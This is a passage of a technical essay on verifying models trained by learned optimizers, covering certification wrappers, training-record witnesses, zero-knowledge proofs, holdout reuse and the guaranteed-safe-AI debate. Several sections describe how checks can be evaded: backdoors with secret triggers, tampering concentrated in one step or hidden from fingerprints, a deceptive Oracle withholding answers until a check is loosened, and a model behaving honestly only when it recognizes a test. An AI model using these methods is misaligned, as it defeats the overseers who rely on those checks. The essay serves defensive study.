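Later steps of the main network can amplify a small change to an earlier state. The network has 32 steps, and the module can intervene from the middle onward. Each step can enlarge a difference between two states by a factor of up to 1.386, so the 15 steps after the first intervention could enlarge it about 134-fold. With a bound this loose, the checker would have to reject many harmless changes.

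The checker gets a tighter bound by tracking a region around the states the network actually computed. The region must be large enough to contain the states the unmodified network would have had. Its radius r grows roughly as

r_next = L · r + (size of the new change)

where L bounds how much the step can enlarge differences within that region. L is often well below the worst case because the network's activation function, tanh, flattens out for large inputs. At the last step, the checker converts the radius into a limit on how far the probabilities can have moved. The tighter factors raised the average improvement in loss from 0.0041 to 0.0065.

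If the limits hold, the system serves the new predictions. Otherwise, the checker tries a more precise bound, and if that fails too, the system serves the old network's predictions for the whole call. This guard checks one set of predictions instead of a training step.

A much simpler wrapper can provide the same floor. It runs the old network and an updated one, then serves the mixture

e^(−H) · p_old + (1 − e^(−H)) · p_updated

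With H = 0.1, the mixed prediction is about 90% the old prediction and 10% the updated one. The floor holds as long as the updated network outputs valid probabilities, so that network could have been trained with any learned optimizer. The drawback is having to run two networks. A more flexible mixing rule took 2.18 times as long as the old network alone and improved the loss by 0.0051. Reference-Tail Trust took 1.42 times as long and improved it by 0.0065.

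### Proved and estimated claims on ogbn-arxiv

The main test used ogbn-arxiv, a standard dataset of research papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's subject. The old network was right 75.9% of the time. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez ran 2,048 calls of 4,096 papers each, some with disturbances such as missing links or noisy inputs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
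| No class falls below 37% of its old probability | Proof, for every paper |
| The average loss in a call rises by at most 0.05 | Proof, for every call |
| The average loss rises by more than 0.002 in at most 0.95% of calls | 12 such calls out of 2,048 |
| At most 0.51% of predictions change from right to wrong | A random sample of labelled papers |
| The loss falls by at least 0.0062 on average | The same 2,048 calls |

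The proved claims hold for any input and need no labels. The estimated claims have 95% confidence and apply only to calls drawn in the same way as the sample. With smaller calls, for example, the floor still holds, but noticeable losses are more common. In development tests, the upper bound on the frequency of these losses rose from 1.01% with 4,096 papers per call to 7.36% with 64.

The estimates are needed because the proved limit, 0.05, is 25 times the 0.002 rise that the researchers treat as noticeable. Lowering the limit to 0.002 rules out a noticeable rise but also reduces the average improvement from 0.0065 to 0.0020.

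The improvement is small in either case. A fall of 0.0065 in the loss raises the probability of the correct class by about 0.65% of its value on a typical paper. The protection against worse predictions is the stronger result. Without the limits, the learned changes improved the loss by 0.0039 on average but made 159 of the 2,048 calls noticeably worse. Only seven calls fell back to the old predictions at the final check. A simpler correction of the old network's output, under the same floor, improved the loss by almost as much, 0.0056, at 1.25 times the old running time.

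The floor is relative to the old network, so it is only as useful as that network's predictions. If the old network gave the correct class a probability of 1%, the guarantee is that the new probability will be at least 0.37%.

### Why the record of training matters

Some properties, such as differential privacy, can't be verified by examining the finished model alone. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some models flaws that no efficient inspection can find. A test on held-out data will usually miss a flaw that appears only with a secret trigger, because the data is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

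A trustworthy record of the training run would provide evidence that the weights alone can't. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system for producing one. The trainer first declares the starting weights and an update function, which covers everything that happens in a training step, including the optimizer. The system then works as follows:

1. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's memory and the batch of data. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the contents.
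2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and memory.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far. In about 1% of cases, this number triggers a replay.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared function on the same inputs and compares the results with the record.
5. It signs the new entry and links it to the previous one, so that later edits would break the chain.

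The trainer has to commit to the result before anyone knows which steps the system will replay, so the trainer cannot cheat only on steps that will not be replayed.

For a language model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, the system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can check the record on one processor core without repeating the training run.

### What the record proves

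A valid record is evidence that the trainer applied the declared function to the declared data, and it can show whether a particular text was in that data. It provides no evidence that the function is good. If the function contains Celo2, the record supports the claim that Celo2 produced the weights, and would support it equally well if the run had diverged. A flaw in the optimizer's own parameters, such as tampering in a copy of VeLO from a public repository, would be part of the declared function, so every replay would reproduce it.

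Someone also has to read the function. Liu and Sharma allow the trainer to keep it secret, in which case the record shows only that the same function ran throughout. To confirm that a run was differentially private, an auditor would need to see the clipping and noise in the code and have assurance that the trainer drew the noise at random and kept it secret. The secrecy matters because a replay can reproduce the noise only from a stored seed. A projection is easier to verify, because anyone with the final weights can check whether they are in the permitted set.

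The evidence is strong only against repeated cheating. If every replay of a false update exposes it, the probability that k false updates all escape detection is 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread undeclared changes to the data evenly over the run, and the system caught nearly every attack of the size that earlier research had found effective. At this replay rate, a trainer who put all the tampering into one step would usually escape detection. Replaying more steps would help but take more time.

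### How the fingerprint can miss a change

Even a replay might not expose a false update, because the system compares fingerprints of the weights instead of all the weights. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which gives a shorter list of numbers, and then hashes the result. Suppose a row has two weights and the fingerprint uses

0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂

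Changing either weight alone changes this number, but adding 0.8 to w₁ and subtracting 0.6 from w₂ leaves it the same. In general, if the fingerprint keeps l numbers per row, a change that leaves those numbers the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

Each replay therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight. The proof relies on this comparison to catch changes that the fingerprint misses, but the resulting bound is very weak for a large model. If l is 20, such a change might alter only 21 of two billion weights, and the random comparison would select one of them about once in 100 million replays.

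The evidence that the fingerprint protects against such changes is mainly experimental. On a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that would alter the answers to chosen inputs without altering the fingerprint. They couldn't change those answers much without also disrupting the model's predictions on its training text, and the fingerprint still detected the altered models. A better search method might find changes that the fingerprint misses.

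The record also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the entries. The researchers disguise the code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program. Their formal argument assumes a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but producing one would be slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust a program on the trainer's machine. It lets the trainer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing private inputs such as the data and weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, because the procedure is encoded in the calculation that the verifier checks.

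Such a proof covers every step, so it detects a single false update that sampled replays could miss. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes proofs of single properties, such as a proof that each step of a differentially private run clipped the gradients and added the declared noise.

The main obstacle is computing time. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compares a zero-knowledge proof with an audit in which a trusted third party repeats the training. For one pass of logistic regression over about 262,000 examples, training and proving took 72 seconds, while training and auditing took 7 seconds. However, the auditor has to see the data, which the zero-knowledge proof avoids.

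Training is harder to prove for neural networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second of proving time per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per update for another system, Kaizen, on the image network VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take about 104 days to prove. *zkLLMPoT* also gives a figure of around 100 hours for proving a differentially private run on CIFAR-10.

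Kaizen keeps the final proof short. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each new proof covers both the current update and the validity of the previous proof, so the proof's size doesn't grow with the number of updates. The proving time still grows, and a learned optimizer would add to it because the proof would have to cover the optimizer network's calculation for every weight at every step.

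### Proving a score instead of a training run

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving only how well the finished model performs. The trainer first commits to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them.

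| Method | What it establishes | Size of model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | The declared function ran on the declared data, checked by sampled replays | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time |
| zkDL | Every calculation in an update was correct | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen | Every calculation in an update was correct | About 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per update |
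| zkLLMPoT | The finished model gets a stated score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per proof, for the operations measured |

The proof leaves out the optimizer and the training steps, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the run or on the update rule. It could serve as the safety test in a Seldonian procedure for a model whose owner wants to keep the weights secret. If the auditor drew the test texts at random from the intended distribution, the proved scores could be used in the same kind of statistical bound.

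The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, which makes the calculation easier to prove. The copy's answers can differ slightly from the original's, so an auditor would need to check that users get the rounded version or measure how much the two differ.

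## The argument that a wrapper certifies what the optimizer cannot

Many of the guarantees from projections, guards and final tests pass the replacement test. This suggests a general argument that nobody has to understand or trust the optimizer as long as hand-written code around it guarantees the result. The argument has five premises.

| Premise | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Checkability | Code can check a condition that expresses the wanted property |
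| Enforcement | The wrapper enforces that condition for every possible proposal |
| Isolation | The optimizer can't influence the check by another route |
| Usefulness | The permitted set contains useful models |
| Sufficiency | Meeting the condition secures the outcome people care about |

Checkability, enforcement and isolation together imply that the condition holds, whatever the optimizer proposes. Showing that the model is safe also requires sufficiency, because weights that meet the condition can still produce a useless spam filter.

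A wrapper can be perfectly safe without being useful, by never releasing a model, but then there is no reason to train one.

### Conditions that code can check

A limit on the length of a weight vector is exact, so it can be checked. "Harmless advice" is much harder to define precisely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although they argue for formal guarantees. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An engineer could instead require that a system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking that rule, or a rule against lying, would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

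Engineers can often find a measurable stand-in for their real goal, but it may stop tracking that goal once training optimizes for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a company counts complaints to measure how much legitimate mail its spam filter blocks. A filter that deletes mail silently will do well on this measure, because users rarely complain about messages they never knew existed.

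One response is to choose a condition that is stricter than necessary but easy to state. A warehouse robot that always stays at least two metres from people can't run into them, and nobody has to define harm to check the distance. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly argues for specifying which states a system must avoid instead of trying to capture human preferences as a whole.

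A broader objection comes from computability theory. No program can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, and some researchers conclude that nobody could show a superintelligent system to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, replies that particular programs can still be predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Neither the computability result nor NIST's proof prevents code from computing the length of a finite list of weights. A wrapper can also reject anything it can't confirm, so it doesn't have to decide every case correctly.

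### Code and hardware that enforce the condition

Enforcement can fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as a comparison that accepts invalid numbers. It can also fail because of the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines that ran them.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars to show how narrow a proof about software can be. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

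For a weight limit, however, the gap between the proof and the released model is small, since anyone can check the weights. More complicated conditions may need a formal proof, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. The other 80% of the risk in Dickson's example is mainly a problem for sufficiency, because it concerns whether correct software leads to a successful landing.

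### Reusing one probe set

An optimizer could bypass a check if its code could overwrite the limit or change the weights afterwards. This is easy to prevent with a learned optimizer, because its network only outputs numbers and hand-written code does the rest. A less obvious way to bypass the check is through the data it uses.

Suppose each proposed update leaves a model's true loss unchanged but randomly raises or lowers its loss on a fixed probe set by 0.001. A guard that rejects every rise will accept about 500 of the first 1,000 proposals, so the probe loss will fall by about 0.5 although the model is no better. The small errors accumulate because the guard keeps selecting updates that happen to suit the same examples.

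In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem with an artificial dataset of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which are kept out of training to test the result. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either. The classifier then predicted each label by a majority vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on both sets because the analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to test the result.

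The same researchers show how to limit the damage by counting the answers a test has given. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible records of what the test revealed. Suppose a fresh holdout set would wrongly pass any particular bad model with probability β. If each new model depends on the holdout set only through the earlier answers, the chance of wrongly passing the next one is at most

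2ᵏβ

In the earlier test of a spam filter on 1,000 legitimate messages, a filter that blocked 1% of such mail had a 2.9% chance of passing. After six earlier answers, the bound is 64 × 2.9%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing, though the real risk could be much lower.

A probe set lasts longer when the guard rarely rejects a proposal, because a record of nearly all acceptances contains little information about the set. Suppose β is one in a billion and a guard has tested 1,000 proposals.

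| Most rejections allowed so far | Possible records | Bound on wrongly passing the next bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 500,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | About 167 million | 17% |
| 4 | About 42 billion | Vacuous |

The guard has to stop or switch to fresh data when it reaches the limit. A guard around a poor optimizer will reject many proposals, so it loses this guarantee soonest in the runs where it matters most. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a companion paper from 2014, mentions that Blum and Hardt used a similar analysis for machine learning competition leaderboards.

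Dwork and colleagues also offer Thresholdout, a method that reveals less about the holdout set. If a model's training and holdout results roughly agree, the method returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with added noise. The proof uses differential privacy. If no single holdout example has much effect on the answers, an analyst can't easily tailor a model to those examples. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in the experiment. But it can handle only a limited number of cases where the two results disagree, and its noise would make small differences in loss even harder for a guard to detect.

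### Rewards for changing future data

Meta-training can create another route when a model's outputs affect the data it will receive later. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An ordinary training step doesn't reward driving users away because it scores only the current prediction, but an outer loop that scores performance many steps later can reward it.

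Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's.

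Models trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad prediction. The loss function had not changed, but the outer loop had kept the models that benefited from easier data.

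A similar effect appeared in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both what users liked and who stayed. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but user interests and the user base also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused more change at the same level of accuracy. The simulation had this feedback built in, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real service.

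These results apply only indirectly to today's learned optimizers. Population-based training copies a model's weights as well as its settings, so its outer loop has more control than one that can only adjust an update rule. Celo2's meta-training used fixed image datasets, so no model could change its own future data. The concern would be more serious if engineers meta-trained an optimizer on reinforcement learning or on data from live users. Meta-training with a guard in place could cause a related problem if every run used the same probe set, because it might favour updates that pass on those particular examples.

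Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the reward for influencing the data by rotating models through separate copies of the environment, so that one model's influence would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Removing meta-training doesn't always solve the problem either. In a related test, a standard reinforcement learning method without an outer loop learned the unwanted behaviour in three of five runs.

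The simplest protection is a check that uses no data, such as a limit on the length of the weight vector. A check that needs data should use examples that neither training nor meta-training has used.

### Useful models in the permitted set

One acceptable model that meets the condition is enough to show that the condition allows useful models. Engineers who already have such a model can start from it, as Cao and colleagues did with their backup controller. It is harder to tell how much better a model could be without the condition. Strict limits can reduce performance, as the lower accuracy of image models with small Lipschitz constants shows.

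Ammann gives an example from biology. To rule out dangerous viruses, a checker could reject any genetic sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter human cells. This test doesn't require predicting the whole course of a disease, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Even if the checker is proven to work, whether losing those therapies is acceptable depends on what people want to make.

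### Selection inside the permitted set

Sufficiency is the hardest premise, because the optimizer still chooses among the permitted models. In the earlier example with two weights, solutions with zero loss gave predictions ranging from −5 to 2.5. Even if 99.9% of permitted models were good, an optimizer could consistently pick a bad one.

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) considers an extreme version of this problem, in which a powerful but untrustworthy system, the Oracle, searches for outputs that meet a user's stated goal. Let S be the set of outputs that meet the goal and D the set of dangerous outputs in S. The Oracle may prefer the dangerous outputs, but Fischer assumes that they are very rare.

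The user draws a random hash function, which assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs assigned 0. These outputs form a random subset R. The union bound and Chebyshev's inequality, two standard results in probability, give

Pr(R contains a dangerous output) ≤ |D| / m
Pr(R contains no output that meets the goal) < m / |S|

where |D| and |S| are the sizes of the two sets. With a million dangerous outputs, 10¹⁸ that meet the goal and m = 10¹², each probability is at most one in a million. The Oracle can know the hash function, because knowing it doesn't help if R contains nothing dangerous.

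Choosing m is difficult because the user knows neither size. If the Oracle returns nothing, the user may be tempted to lower m to make the search easier. At m = 100,000, R would contain about ten dangerous outputs on average. Fischer warns that a deceptive Oracle could withhold good answers until the user lowers m, and suggests comparing several different Oracles.

The method is also a poor fit for training neural networks. Changing the last binary digit of a weight hardly affects a model, so a dangerous model with a billion weights has about 2 to the power of a billion near copies. Unless m were larger than that, some of the copies would probably pass. Celo2 also couldn't carry out the search, because the gradients of the loss can't be used to reach a particular hash value.

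The commenter gwern disputes the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare, because plans can be dangerous for what they leave out. In gwern's example, a plan for cancer research uses a database with a default password, which lets strangers steal the Oracle's weights. Every version of the plan could contain this flaw if nothing led the Oracle to account for password security. Fischer replies that ordinary security measures can deal with such mistakes, and that removing a hostile optimizer's influence is still valuable. That seems right, but it means that random selection protects only against rare dangers.

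Another way to limit selection is to prove that only one solution meets the condition. Ammann points out that the system can then influence the world only by giving or withholding that answer, which is at most one bit of information per question. In the two-weight example, requiring the smallest sum of squared weights as well as zero loss leaves only (2, 1). Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable for a deep network, where even swapping two hidden units gives different weights with the same outputs.

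Celo2's tiny network can't plan to deceive anyone, so the Oracle is a much worse case than engineers face today. But sufficiency can fail without deception. The learned optimizer that drifted toward small weights was biased toward some solutions over equally good ones. Nobody had specified that bias, and another optimizer's bias could be harmful.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader version of the wrapper argument for advanced AI. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds how reliably it does. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system was produced, and the system can remain a black box.

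The argument starts from the fact that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. Its proponents compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call provable compliance with human requirements the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

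The model of the world is what connects a checked condition to an outcome, so sufficiency depends on its accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in it weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee falls to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One proposal is therefore to give guarantees for limited periods and use monitors that switch to a backup system when observations no longer match the model.

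Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson misdescribes the proposal as a promise of zero failures, when it also allows a proved limit on the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but even such a limit requires a model reliable enough to calculate it.

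Machines that make DNA illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro replies that the machine would need to prove only that a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. That condition is easy to check and enforce, but safety then depends on the board's judgment, and researchers can't make a useful new sequence until the board approves it. Both sides could accept this description, but they disagree about whether the arrangement deserves to be called guaranteed safety.

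Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but to near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann argues that guarantees in many narrow areas could still add up to a great deal of protection.

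Dickson's doubt that AI would make verification much easier before it was too late now looks mistaken for software. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, describes an AI agent from the company Harmonic that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has moved its programme on guaranteed safe AI in the same direction. It dropped the selection process for one part of the programme and expanded the work on mathematical tools (ARIA, 2025), and its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application. This progress helps most with checkability and enforcement for software, and much less with sufficiency where the outcome depends on human bodies or behaviour.

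### A norm limit and an honesty requirement

The five premises give very different results for a limit on the length of a linear classifier's weight vector than for a requirement that a language model be honest.

| Premise | Weights of length at most 1 | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Holds | Fails without a way to read beliefs |
| Enforcement | Holds with exact projection and a check for invalid numbers | Possible only for a stand-in |
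| Isolation | Holds, since the check uses no data | Requires fresh questions that the model can't recognize as a test |
| Usefulness | Holds, since rescaling doesn't change the answers | Plausible, but a model that never answers also passes |
| Sufficiency | Holds for a certified safe distance, fails for accuracy | Fails for most stand-ins |

With the norm limit in place, an input's score gives a valid safe distance, within which changes to the input can't change the classifier's answer, whichever optimizer trained it. Enforcing the limit doesn't make the classifier less useful here, because dividing every weight by the same positive number leaves the sign of the score unchanged. But a stable answer can still be wrong, so meeting the limit doesn't by itself make the classifier safe.

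The first premise is hard to satisfy for honesty. If a model says that 91 is prime, the answer is false, since 91 is 7 × 13, but it doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or contradicted what it had worked out internally. A test on questions with known answers therefore measures accuracy, not honesty. A model could also pass by answering truthfully whenever a question looks like part of a test, which Dalrymple and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on testing alone.

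The argument works better for a narrower requirement. A wrapper around the finished model could compare every quotation in an answer with the document it cites and remove any that don't match word for word. Code can check this for every answer, however the model was trained, and many useful answers would pass. All five premises hold if the aim is to prevent invented quotations from the cited documents, but sufficiency still fails if the aim is honesty, because an accurate quotation can mislead out of context.
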